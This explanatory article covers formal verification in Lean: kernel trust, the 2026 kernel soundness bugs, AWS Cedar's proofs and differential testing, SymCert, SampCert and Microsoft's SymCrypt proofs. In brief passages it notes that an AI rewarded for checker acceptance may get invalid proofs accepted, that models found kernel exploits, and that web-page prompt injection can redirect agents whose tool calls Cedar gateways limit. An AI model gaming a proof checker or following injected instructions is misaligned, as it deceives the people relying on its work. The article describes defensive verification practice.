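# Verifying industrial software in Lean: AWS Cedar, the Lean FRO and proofs written by AI

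## What a Lean proof about a program guarantees, and who builds Lean

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant, so people or AI systems can write proofs in it that a machine then checks. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, began the project in 2013, and it became popular with mathematicians. A program written in Lean is also a mathematical object, so Lean can be used for formal verification, which means writing a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property on every input the statement covers. Amazon uses Lean this way on Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a piece of software. Microsoft uses it on cryptographic code, and AI agents have recently written Lean proofs about a compression library and about code from the messaging app Signal.

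How much a user should rely on software described as "verified" depends on which property the proof establishes, how the proof connects to the code that runs, and what the user must still take on trust.

The usual alternative is testing. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10^22 years, so testers try only a sample. A proof treats the input as an unknown and covers all its possible values at once. De Moura says in an interview for Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* that "if it compiles, there are no counterexamples". This holds only for the property as written, and only if the checker works.

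### From a program to a checked proof

The homepage of Lean carries an example small enough to take apart. Without its special notation it reads:

```lean
def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 1
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) * factorial n

theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first three lines are an ordinary program, which Lean can compile and run. The program takes a natural number (zero included) and multiplies all the numbers from 1 up to it. The line that begins with `theorem` contains the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification is that the result is greater than zero for every `n`. Everything after `by` gives instructions for finding a proof.

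The proof uses induction. For input 0, the program returns 1, which is positive. For input `n + 1`, it returns `(n + 1) * factorial n`. The first factor is positive, and the second is positive by the induction assumption, so the product is too. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs. `grind`, one of Lean's automatic proof-search tools, fills in the steps.

`grind` is complicated and has bugs. These mostly do not matter, because `grind` outputs a full record of every inference, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that record from scratch. The release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) list a fix for a case in which `grind` built a proof that the kernel rejected. Anyone who ran into that bug got an error message rather than a false theorem. De Moura told the podcaster Ben Lorica that to trust a result proved in Lean "you need to trust only the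 kernel" (transcribed in Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026). This is nearly right for a theorem in mathematics, once one has read the statement, but it leaves out a good deal for software.

### What the kernel's approval leaves open

A program can satisfy its specification and still be wrong. `factorial_pos` would also be true of a program that returned 1 for every input. Lean's homepage also proves that every number from 1 to `n` divides `factorial n`, which is false for that program. But other functions satisfy both theorems, including the square of the factorial, which is also positive and divisible by all those numbers. A programmer who squared the result by mistake could therefore still prove both theorems, and Lean's kernel would accept the proofs.

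Mathematicians have the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove the statement would reveal that error, but it would not reveal that a true specification is too weak. The post also examines 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, and estimates that the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

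The function in the theorem also differs from the code that runs. `factorial_pos` is about a mathematical function, while the processor executes machine code that Lean's compiler produced from it. That code relies on a runtime that manages memory and on GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large integers. Lean also lets programmers tell the compiler to substitute a faster implementation for a definition, and the kernel does not check that the two agree. Lean 4.34.0 fixed such a mismatch in a string function, whose compiled behaviour differed from its logical definition. If the production code is in another language, such as Rust or C, somebody also has to connect it to Lean, and verification projects do this in very different ways.

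The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the kernel and, if the claim is about running software, the compiler and the runtime. Some proofs themselves rely on the compiler, because Lean has an option to settle a calculation by running compiled code and taking the answer as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. This is faster, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that external checkers cannot check such proofs, since they have no access to the compiler.

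The same manual explains how thoroughly to check a proof, depending on who wrote it. Between honest colleagues, it is enough to look at the tick marks in the editor and run one command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. Lean's logic has three standard axioms. If a fourth, called `sorryAx`, appears in the list, someone left a gap in the proof or in a result it relies on. Another tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel to catch any theorem that code added to Lean's records unchecked. When the author may be trying to cheat, the manual recommends a program called comparator. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this malicious category. A model doesn't have to mean harm to belong there, because a system rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof will sometimes find a way to get an invalid one accepted.

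Comparator takes two files, one from the person who wants the proof, containing the theorem with the proof left blank, and one from the other party, containing the same theorem with a proof. According to *Comparator*, the tool's documentation on Reservoir, it builds the submission inside a sandbox so that it cannot tamper with anything outside, exports the result as plain data, confirms that the statement and every definition it relies on match the original, checks the axioms against a list, and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Users can also turn on nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey, which is off in the sample configuration. With nanoda on, users need to assume only that at least one of the two checkers is correct, rather than that Lean's kernel is.

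### The Lean FRO

It therefore matters who maintains the kernel. The Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, has done so since July 2023. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded it as a nonprofit under Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations. It has about 20 engineers. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission to improve Lean's scalability, usability, documentation and proof automation, and to make the language self-sustaining.

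A nonprofit with an end date makes sense for this kind of work. Academics get few publications from faster compilation and better manuals, and a company that owned Lean would be under pressure to charge for it or close it off, even though much of its value comes from strangers being able to inspect it and add to it. De Moura told Computer Weekly that an independent nonprofit keeps the community of contributors growing. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, added that users and auditors can see into tools that people build in the open. But the five-year term that began in July 2023 is due to end in July 2028, and firms that base security claims on the kernel will still need someone to repair it after that.

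Philanthropy and industry fund the Lean FRO. Its *About* page lists Alex Gerko, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Simons Foundation International and Convergent Research as supporters. In July 2025 Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to the FRO and $5 million to a new body for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest single donation in the FRO's history, which must exceed Gerko's $5 million.

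This is in tension with de Moura's argument that no single vendor should control the verifier. He is the FRO's chief architect and also works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, where by October 2026 he was a vice president. So the FRO's biggest donor also employs its technical leader and advertises products whose safety case depends on Lean.

Amazon's position could plausibly affect what the FRO builds first. The Lean FRO roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 already lists direct requests from customers as a reason to ship tools for AI agents with Lean. It is much harder to see how a sponsor could get a false theorem accepted and hide it, because the kernel's source is public and anyone can export a proof and recheck it with a program Amazon did not help build. But that safeguard only works if people use it, and according to the same roadmap, outside checking is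 not yet routine for ordinary users.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

A soundness bug is an error in a proof checker that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. In principle, one such bug is enough to let the checker accept a proof of any statement, including "this program never leaks a key", because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a false one.

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, an older rival proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. On 22 July the FRO released Lean 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested that the March result reflected the searching model's ability more than Lean's soundness. The bug was mild because, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker had to run code in the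 same process as the kernel, where more direct ways to cheat already existed, and comparator was not affected.

Comparator did not catch the next bug. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. This open conjecture says that repeatedly applying a simple rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add one) to any positive whole number eventually reaches 1. The disproof had no gaps that Lean could detect, but it was worthless because it exploited a fault in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood and reported it as issue #14576. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

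*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by the forum user skybrian, quotes at length De Moura's explanation of what went wrong. For certain nested data types, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition. This definition omitted parameters that no part of the type used, so the kernel did not check them. De Moura calls this an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have caught the bad argument, but a program can bypass it by passing a definition directly to the kernel. Comparator did not catch the error because it replays proofs through the same kernel.

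Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this fault, but an older version of it accepted Kumar's AI-assisted proof because of an unrelated one. That version wrongly accepted the expression in the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the fault, and nanoda's developer had repaired it about a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation: models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

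More followed. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists another soundness bug that affected comparator users. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further routes to a proof of falsehood, which he had found with the company's internal models, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records the repairs. Nanoda's results on the four best-documented faults were uneven:

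| Fault in the official kernel | Date of fix | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Type parameters that escaped checking (#14576) | 28 July | Did not have it; an older version let the Collatz proof through by a different fault |
| Stored equality checks whose answers depended on the order of earlier ones | 21 August | Caught both known exploits |
| A faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the bogus proof too |
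| Memory corruption when a counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | 21 August | Unaffected, since it does not use that runtime |

The last row shows that the kernel is itself a program and can be affected by faults in whatever it runs on. The August release also began requiring a newer version of GMP, because bugs in older versions could make Lean give unsound results in corner cases.

None of this is much of a threat to engineers who write their own proofs in good faith. Selsam's three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and the FRO wrote in its notes that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources. But proofs that an AI agent wrote and nobody read count as untrusted by the manual's definition, and they make up a growing share of Lean code.

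### Checking with more than one kernel

In response, the FRO plans to make rechecking routine. In its roadmap, it promises a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel or an alternative such as nanoda. A `--paranoid` setting will run every kernel that ships with Lean, and the standard installation will include comparator. The developers have also added internal checks to the official kernel. They plan to keep working with AI companies that have access to unreleased models, which seems an obvious step after Selsam's reports.

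Checkers also have a public benchmark, the Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner announced in January 2026. It tests whether each checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, and ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In late November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs, which shows that they avoid known mistakes. The tests are public, and they don't cover kinds of bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

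The entries are also less varied than their number suggests. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, partly so that one could prove theorems about the checker, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports proofs of correctness for parts of it. But he derived it from the official C++ kernel, and it shared bug #14576. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". In September 2026 the FRO released con-leche, a checker with a Lean proof that it is consistent, meaning that no proof of falsehood can pass it. This gives stronger assurance than running a second checker, although some checker has to approve the consistency proof as well. Con-leche is also not yet a full replacement, since in the November round it declined to process the arena's file of Cedar's proofs, which nanoda processed in about half the official kernel's time.

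If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss about one in a million. That estimate may be roughly right for accidental bugs, and de Moura reasonably concludes in his postmortem that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date. But the misses are not independent when two programmers misread the same rule, as may have happened with the test for propositions, or when someone searches for a proof that defeats both checkers. A second checker also doesn't protect against a flaw in Lean's logic, because every faithful checker would reproduce it. And all 36 entries in the arena could approve a theorem about `factorial` without checking the machine code that computes it. The gap between the proofs and the running code is even wider for Cedar, because Amazon runs Rust code in production and the proofs are about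 a separate program in Lean.

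## How Amazon built and checked Cedar

Any application with more than one user must control what each user can do. Programmers often write these checks into the application's code, where one missing `not` can show private data to strangers and an auditor has to read the program to learn the rules. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) attributes four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023 to mistakes of this kind. With Cedar, developers write the rules, called policies, separately from the program. The application calls Cedar's engine for a decision whenever a user tries to do something.

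### What Cedar decides

Each request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource (the thing they want to act on), and can include context such as the time. Each policy permits or forbids a set of requests. Cedar allows a request if it matches at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and otherwise denies it.

The Cedar team's running example is TinyTodo, a small program for sharing to-do lists. Two of its policies are:

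```
permit(principal,
  action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo");

forbid(principal in Team::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo");
```

Suppose an intern called Aaron tries to create a list. The first policy sets no condition on the principal, so his request satisfies it. The data TinyTodo supplied puts him in the team `interns`, so the request also satisfies the forbid policy, and Cedar denies it. A user outside that team could create one. With only these two policies, nobody could delete a list, because neither permits it.

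If a policy causes an error, for example because its author typed `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner`, Cedar ignores that policy. This is harmless for a permit policy, but ignoring a forbid policy can let through requests it was meant to block. Cedar therefore comes with a validator that checks policies in advance against a schema, which lists the kinds of users, things and attributes in the application.

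### Why the engine exists twice

Amazon's engineers first modelled Cedar in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to find proofs automatically. This worked well for simple facts about allowing and denying access, but less well for the roughly 2,000-line proof that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error. In October 2023 the engineers proposed switching to Lean, explaining that such proofs stay stable only if people spell them out in detail, which is easier in an interactive tool (Cedar 2023). They deprecated the Dafny version in March 2024. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* also cites Lean's speed, libraries and small kernel as advantages.

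*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) discusses two ways to avoid maintaining a Lean model alongside the Rust engine. One was to write the whole product in Lean, prove that a fast version matches a simple one, and deploy the C code that Lean's compiler generates. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many ordinary libraries, and an on-call engineer fixing a failure might have to trace the generated C back to its Lean source. C also isn't memory-safe, so a compiler bug could create a security hole.

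The other way was to verify the Rust code directly with a tool such as Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean. The team judged that the Rust verification tools of the time could not handle much of the standard library, and that engineers would have to contort their code at every release to keep the proofs working.

These are mostly arguments about staffing and maintenance, and Disselkoen and colleagues expected the trade-offs to change as the tools improved. Another Amazon team did deploy verified code. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how that team wrote an authorization engine in Dafny and compiled it to readable Java. Before deployment, the team still compared the engine with 10^15 production samples to check that the specification matched the existing system.

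### Proving the model and testing the Rust

The Cedar team calls its method verification-guided development. It begins with an executable model, a short, readable program that defines the intended behaviour. Without its bookkeeping, the decision in the Lean model is:

```lean
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
then .allow else .deny
```

Here `forbids` and `permits` are the policies that the request satisfies. In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust. The Rust figure includes optimizations, error messages and a 4,114-line parser that has no Lean counterpart.

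The engineers then prove theorems about the model. By 2024 they had written 5,714 lines of proof for seven properties:

- If a request satisfies any forbid policy, Cedar denies it.
- If it satisfies no permit policy, Cedar denies it.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy applied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference.
- Checking only the policies that Cedar selects as relevant gives the same decision as checking all of them.
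- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every function in the model finishes.

The first three follow almost immediately from the two lines of code above. Most of the work went into the validator, whose proof took 18 person-days and fills 4,686 of the 5,714 lines.

None of these theorems is about the Rust program. To check that the two programs agree, the team uses differential random testing. A generator creates policies, data and requests, both programs process them, and any difference in output is a bug in one or the other. If the inputs were purely random, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and both programs would just report errors. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies and requests about that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just `true` or `false`, so the team added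 another generator that produces more varied expressions.

Disselkoen and colleagues ran each test target for six hours a day, which generated millions of inputs for most targets. The six-hour limit was arbitrary, but the tests were reaching little new code by the end of a run. Where no model exists, they test properties of the Rust code alone. For example, they print a random policy as text, parse the text, and check that the result is the same policy. Amazon releases a new version only when the model, proofs and tests are all up to date.

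### The bugs that each method found and missed

Work on the proofs uncovered 4 bugs, and random testing found 21. Comparing Rust with Lean revealed only 10 of those 21. The other 11, mostly in the parser and formatter, came from testing properties of the Rust code alone.

The comparisons also exposed mistakes in the model, which rejected the valid internet address `::`. An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a string, but one program counted bytes and the other characters, so "café" could have length five or four. Neither program was clearly wrong, but the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users too.

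Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed:

| Why the tests missed them | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The generators did not produce an input that triggered the bug | The Rust evaluator implemented `in` incorrectly; it accepted an invalid decimal number; the validator ran forever on certain inputs |
| The generators did not systematically produce malformed policies or schemas | The parser crashed on some malformed policies; it accepted others; the schema parser accepted unknown attributes |
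| No test called that part of the library | Filling in a policy template could crash; some policies failed to convert to the JSON format; the validator mishandled policies made from templates |

Lean requires a proof that every recursive function finishes, and the team found the endless loop while trying to write one. The inputs that triggered it were so rare that random testing would probably never have found the loop.

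The bug in the `in` operation is more worrying. This operation tests whether someone belongs to a group, so the rule about interns depends on it. The developers fixed the bug before they published Cedar's source code, but no theorem about the model could have ruled it out. Amazon has tested, but not proved, that the Rust engine agrees with the model. If a fault appears on one random input in a billion and the inputs are independent, a run of ten million inputs has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a year of daily runs has about a 97% chance. If the generator never produces an input that triggers the fault, the tests will never find it.

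Cedar's public repositories still keep the Rust engine separate from the Lean model, proofs and testing framework, and Cedar's security documentation still relies on differential testing to connect the validator's proof to the production code. According to Lean's *Test "cedar"*, Lean's official kernel checks the whole development in under two and a half minutes, and about twenty other checkers also accept it. The development comes to 15.9 million lines in a low-level export format that includes library code. A kernel bug is therefore a much smaller worry for Cedar's users than a mismatch between the model and the Rust code.

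Code around the engine can also fail. *CVE-2026-55773 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in CedarJava, the library for using Cedar from Java. One of the library's functions, which the Lean theorems don't cover, turned values into Cedar code without escaping quotation marks, so a carefully chosen value could insert extra code.

### SymCert and the analysis of policies

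Even a correct engine will apply a mistaken policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application where one policy lets people see their own photos and any public photos. A developer splits it into simpler policies and adds one that forbids access to private photos. Because a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, owners can no longer see their own private photos.

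Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit, catches this by comparing the old and new policies on every possible request. It builds a logical formula that can be made true exactly when the two policies disagree on some request. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar data can be made true.

The weak point is the translation, because if it is subtly wrong, the solver correctly solves the wrong problem and nobody notices. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) addresses this with a Lean framework for building analyses and proving them correct. An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every valid request and set of data. It is complete if every violation it reports is real. A program that always reported a violation would be sound but useless, so completeness matters too.

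Torlak's example is an online learning site where one policy lets every user take a course if it is in the category CS (computer science) and has level "100". Does this policy deny everything? SymCert looks for a counterexample, meaning a request that the policy allows. Let `r` be an unknown course, and let `above(x)` be the set of all categories that contain `x`, directly or indirectly. In slightly simplified form, the solver has to satisfy three conditions:

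```
CS ∉ above(CS)
if CS ∈ above(r), then above(CS) ⊆ above(r)
CS ∈ above(r) and level(r) = "100"
```

The first condition prevents CS from containing itself. The second puts the course inside everything that contains CS, and the third is the policy's own test. If no values satisfied all three, the policy would deny every request.

The solver finds values in which the course is named "Lean 101", its level is "100", and every course is in both CS and a category called All. It also puts every category inside All, including All itself, but in Cedar's data a category can never contain itself. The conditions ruled out such a loop only for CS, the one category the policy mentions. Ruling it out for every possible category would require a formula about infinitely many categories, and solvers often time out on such formulas or return "unknown".

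SymCert therefore repairs the solver's answer by keeping what it chose for the entities the policy can reach, here Lean 101 and CS, and removing every other entity from all categories. All then belongs to no category, so the loop is gone. The policy's result stays the same because Cedar doesn't need to know what contains All to evaluate the policy. SymCert then discards everything except the few entities involved and returns an ordinary request, in which a user called Alice takes Lean 101. Earlier work on Cedar had no verified way to turn the solver's infinite answer into a finite example, so nobody could prove an analysis complete.

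The central theorem about the translation is that filling in a formula's unknowns with real data gives the same result as running Cedar on that data. The team first tried to prove this directly in Dafny. Each step had to handle running the policy, translating it and filling in the unknowns at once. The proof reached about 8,000 lines while covering only part of the language, and it was fragile and hard to maintain.

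Torlak splits the theorem into two simpler ones. *Interpretability* means that filling in unknown values before or after translation gives the same result. For example, the translator turns the condition `resource.level == "100"` for a course of unknown level `x` into the formula `x = "100"`, which becomes true when "100" is filled in for `x`. Filling in the level first gives `"100" == "100"`, which the translator simplifies to true. *Reducibility* means that when nothing is unknown, the translator's output is Cedar's own answer. Together, the two theorems show that filling in values after translation also gives Cedar's answer, because it gives the same result as translating known data. This last argument takes four lines in Lean.

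The full proof development is 21,747 lines, longer than the Dafny attempt, but it covers the whole language and the developers can reuse it. Every part of SymCert builds its formulas with the same small functions, and the developers prove the two properties once for each function. They logged 505 person-hours on proofs and 158 on models, about four months of full-time work for one person. Torlak gives the ratio of proof to modelling hours as 5:1, but these totals make it about 3:1. The 5:1 figure appears to exclude 47 hours of modelling work on the interface to the solver, which the developers trust without proof.

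Once the framework was in place, modelling and proving five analyses took one working day. The analyses check whether a set of policies allows everything, denies everything, or implies, is equivalent to or does not overlap with another set. Extending SymCert to cover later additions to the Cedar language was also fairly quick. Enumerated types took a few minutes, tags took four days, and dates and durations took a developer new to Lean eight days. Those eight days do not include the 26 days already spent adding dates to the core Cedar model and its proofs.

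The theorems still assume that the solver is correct. Amazon has ported SymCert and the five analyses to Rust for its production service, and it tests the Rust version daily against the Lean original. So, as with the engine, the proofs cover the Lean code and don't directly cover the Rust code that runs in production.

### Limiting what AI agents may do

Amazon now uses Cedar to restrict AI agents. The Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). When an agent tries to use a tool, for example to refund a customer, the call goes through a gateway outside the agent's code. The gateway uses Cedar to evaluate the call and blocks it if no policy permits it. The policies still apply even if a malicious instruction hidden in a web page changes what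 the agent tries to do.

The guarantee is that the engine applies the policies as written to each tool call that passes through the gateway. This guarantee rests partly on tests of the Rust engine, because the proofs are about the Lean model. The proofs don't cover whether the policies are wise or what the agent does within the limits they set.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example policy that allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed-in identity that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. If it writes 50 when the customer ordered 5, the call satisfies the policy, and only a check outside the policy can catch the error.

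Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model turn it into Cedar. The service then validates the draft and runs Cedar Analysis on it. The analysis finds a policy that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, or one that covers orders "at least 100 or below 100" and so allows everything. It wouldn't find a refund limit of $5,000 where the administrator meant $500, because that policy is logically consistent.

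Byron Cook told Computer Weekly that the scariest failures are silent gaps in a policy that authorize something its designers never intended. Analysis can rule out such a gap only if someone has stated the property that the gap would violate, so his claim that formal verification eliminates this risk is too strong.

Cedar also evaluates each call separately, so an agent that may issue refunds below $500 can issue a hundred of them. To address this, Amazon created Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions about an agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now tells AgentCore users to write policies in Dogwood, although plain Cedar policies still work. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar's automated analysis does not support these conditions, and that they are easy to get wrong. Suppose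 a policy caps transfers at $5,000 in total and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. Changing one word in the policy determines whether it adds up completed transfers or requests. If it adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks. The engine blocks the third transfer only if the policy adds up requests.

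## Differential privacy, cryptography and the tools for verifying ordinary code

Only tests connect Cedar's theorems to its production engine. Two other projects connect proofs to running code more directly. Amazon's SampCert is verified Lean code that a translator turns into the code that runs. Microsoft works in the opposite direction, translating the Rust code in its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, into Lean to prove theorems about it.

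### SampCert and exact random noise

AWS Clean Rooms lets companies query their combined data without showing one another the records. But even a total can reveal private information about one person. If a clinic reports 100 diabetic patients, and 101 after Alice registers, anyone who sees both figures learns that she has diabetes. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the operator chooses ε. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1.

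For counts, the noise can come from the discrete Laplace distribution, which gives each whole number `k` a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). If the true count is 100, the published answer `n` has probability proportional to e^(−ε|n − 100|), and if it is 101, to e^(−ε|n − 101|). The distances from `n` to 100 and to 101 differ by 1, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, as the guarantee requires.

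A slightly wrong sampler breaks this argument. A sampler might work perfectly except that it never returns 60, which should come up about once in 8,000 draws when ε = 0.1. An answer of 160 would then prove that the true count was not 100, so anyone who knew it was either 100 or 101 could conclude that Alice was in the data. Omitting 60 would barely change the sampler's average or spread, so testing those would probably not reveal the error. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic creates gaps like this, and the computer scientist Ilya Mironov showed that attackers can exploit them.

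SampCert's samplers avoid floating-point numbers. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), presented at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2025, describes more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. The proofs show that the samplers for the discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions return each number with exactly the right probability, and that adding noise from these samplers to a query's result gives the stated level of privacy. They also cover repeated queries, whose privacy losses add up.

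The Gaussian privacy proof depends on the sum of a bell curve's heights at the whole numbers. Unlike the area under the curve, this sum changes as the centre moves, and the proof needs it to be largest when the centre is itself a whole number. The Poisson summation formula rewrites the sum as a series of waves that all peak at those centres. Mathlib already contained the formula, so SampCert's developers could use it.

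According to Reservoir's *SampCert*, AWS uses the samplers in Clean Rooms Differential Privacy. A purpose-built translator converts the Lean code to Dafny, and Dafny's compiler converts that to Python, so AWS does not use Lean's compiler to run them. The developers also offer a way to compile the Lean code directly, with 57 extra lines of C++. Nobody writes a second version by hand, so a programmer cannot misread the model, as one could with Cedar. But users must trust the translator, Dafny's compiler, Python and the source of random bits, which the proof assumes to be perfect.

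Exactness does not make SampCert's samplers slow. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* reports that SampCert samples discrete Gaussians more than twice as fast as a sampler by Clément Canonne and colleagues. Slides that the Lean FRO presented in June 2026 instead claim this speedup over diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library, which is faster than SampCert when the noise has a small standard deviation. Diffprivlib's running time grows in proportion to the standard deviation, while SampCert's stays constant.

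### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

Microsoft cannot generate SymCrypt from Lean, because product engineers have to own and tune the code. It uses Aeneas to translate their Rust instead. Take a function that adds one to a number belonging to its caller:

```rust
fn increment(x: &mut u32) {
    *x = *x + 1;
}
```

The `&mut` marks a mutable reference, which lets the function change the caller's variable. In Lean, the function becomes essentially:

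```lean
def increment (x : U32) : Result U32 :=
  x + 1#u32
```

The Lean function takes the old value and returns the new one without modifying anything, and Aeneas translates the caller to use the new value from then on. In C this translation could be wrong, because another pointer might refer to the same variable, and a proof would have to keep track of every such pointer. Rust's compiler forbids any other access to the variable while the mutable reference is in use, so returning a new value has the same effect on the rest of the program as changing the variable in place.

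`Result` is there because the addition can fail. A `u32` holds numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and adding one to the largest makes a Rust program panic, which means that it stops with an error, or wrap round to 0 if the build has overflow checks turned off. A theorem about the function therefore needs a condition:

```lean
theorem increment_spec (x : U32)
  (h : x.val + 1 ≤ U32.max) :
  increment x {| r => r.val = x.val + 1 |}
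```

If `x + 1` fits, the function succeeds and returns `x + 1`. Without the condition `h`, the theorem is false. The proof for each verified function that calls `increment` must still show that the number it passes is small enough.

### What Microsoft has verified in SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux. Most of it is still C and assembly, but Microsoft is gradually moving it to Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, a report from July 2026, announced complete proofs for the Rust versions of ML-KEM and SHA-3 in the preview builds of Windows. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, added more algorithms in September:

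| Algorithm and its use | Status of the Rust code | Lines of specification | Lines of Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 and SHAKE: fingerprints of data | Deployed | 140 | 1,741 |
| ML-KEM: key agreement meant to resist quantum computers | Deployed | 308 | 2,349 |
| AES and AES-GCM: encryption | Migration under way, partly experimental | 205 | 3,194 |
| SHA-2: fingerprints of data | Experimental | 224 | 1,297 |
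| HMAC and HKDF: authentication and key derivation | Experimental | 195 | 371 |
| ML-DSA: signatures meant to resist quantum computers | Experimental | 500 | 3,352 |
| FrodoKEM: a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM | Experimental | 347 | 1,337 |
| HPKE: public-key encryption built from the others | Experimental | 502 | 1,082 |

The theorems show that the code never panics and returns what the published standard prescribes. The specifications follow the standards almost line by line, including the loops, so that a cryptographer can compare the two. The specifications can also be run, though slowly, and the team checks them against the official test values.

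Some of the proofs require more than arithmetic. ML-KEM fills arrays by drawing 12-bit numbers from SHAKE's output and discarding any that are 3,329 or more, and the code doesn't limit the number of draws. An AI agent proved that the loop must end, using an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe. SHAKE's output would eventually repeat, and each repetition contains a stretch of zeros, which are small enough to keep. The repetition period is extremely long, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop ends soon.

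The work also found three bugs. FrodoKEM's code compares two arrays by collecting their differences in a 16-bit number, subtracting one and shifting the result right. The result should be zero whenever the arrays differ, but the code shifted by 8 places instead of 16, so some differences gave a nonzero result. If all 16 bits differed, the function reported that the arrays were equal, and the code could then return a value that depended on the secret when it should have rejected the input. The other two bugs were an error in SHAKE, which produced some wrong bytes when output was requested in several pieces, and a slightly wrong runtime check in ML-KEM. SymCrypt's engineers had independently found the SHAKE error by differential testing, and an outside audit had found the ML-KEM one.

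Ho and colleagues set out what users still have to trust:

- The specifications match the standards, and the main theorems say what users need.
- Charon, which extracts the code from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translate it correctly.
- Lean's kernel is sound, and so are two proof tools that rely on compiled code.
- The hand-written descriptions of some Rust library functions and special processor instructions are right.
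- The Rust compiler produces correct machine code, and programs that call the library respect its conditions.

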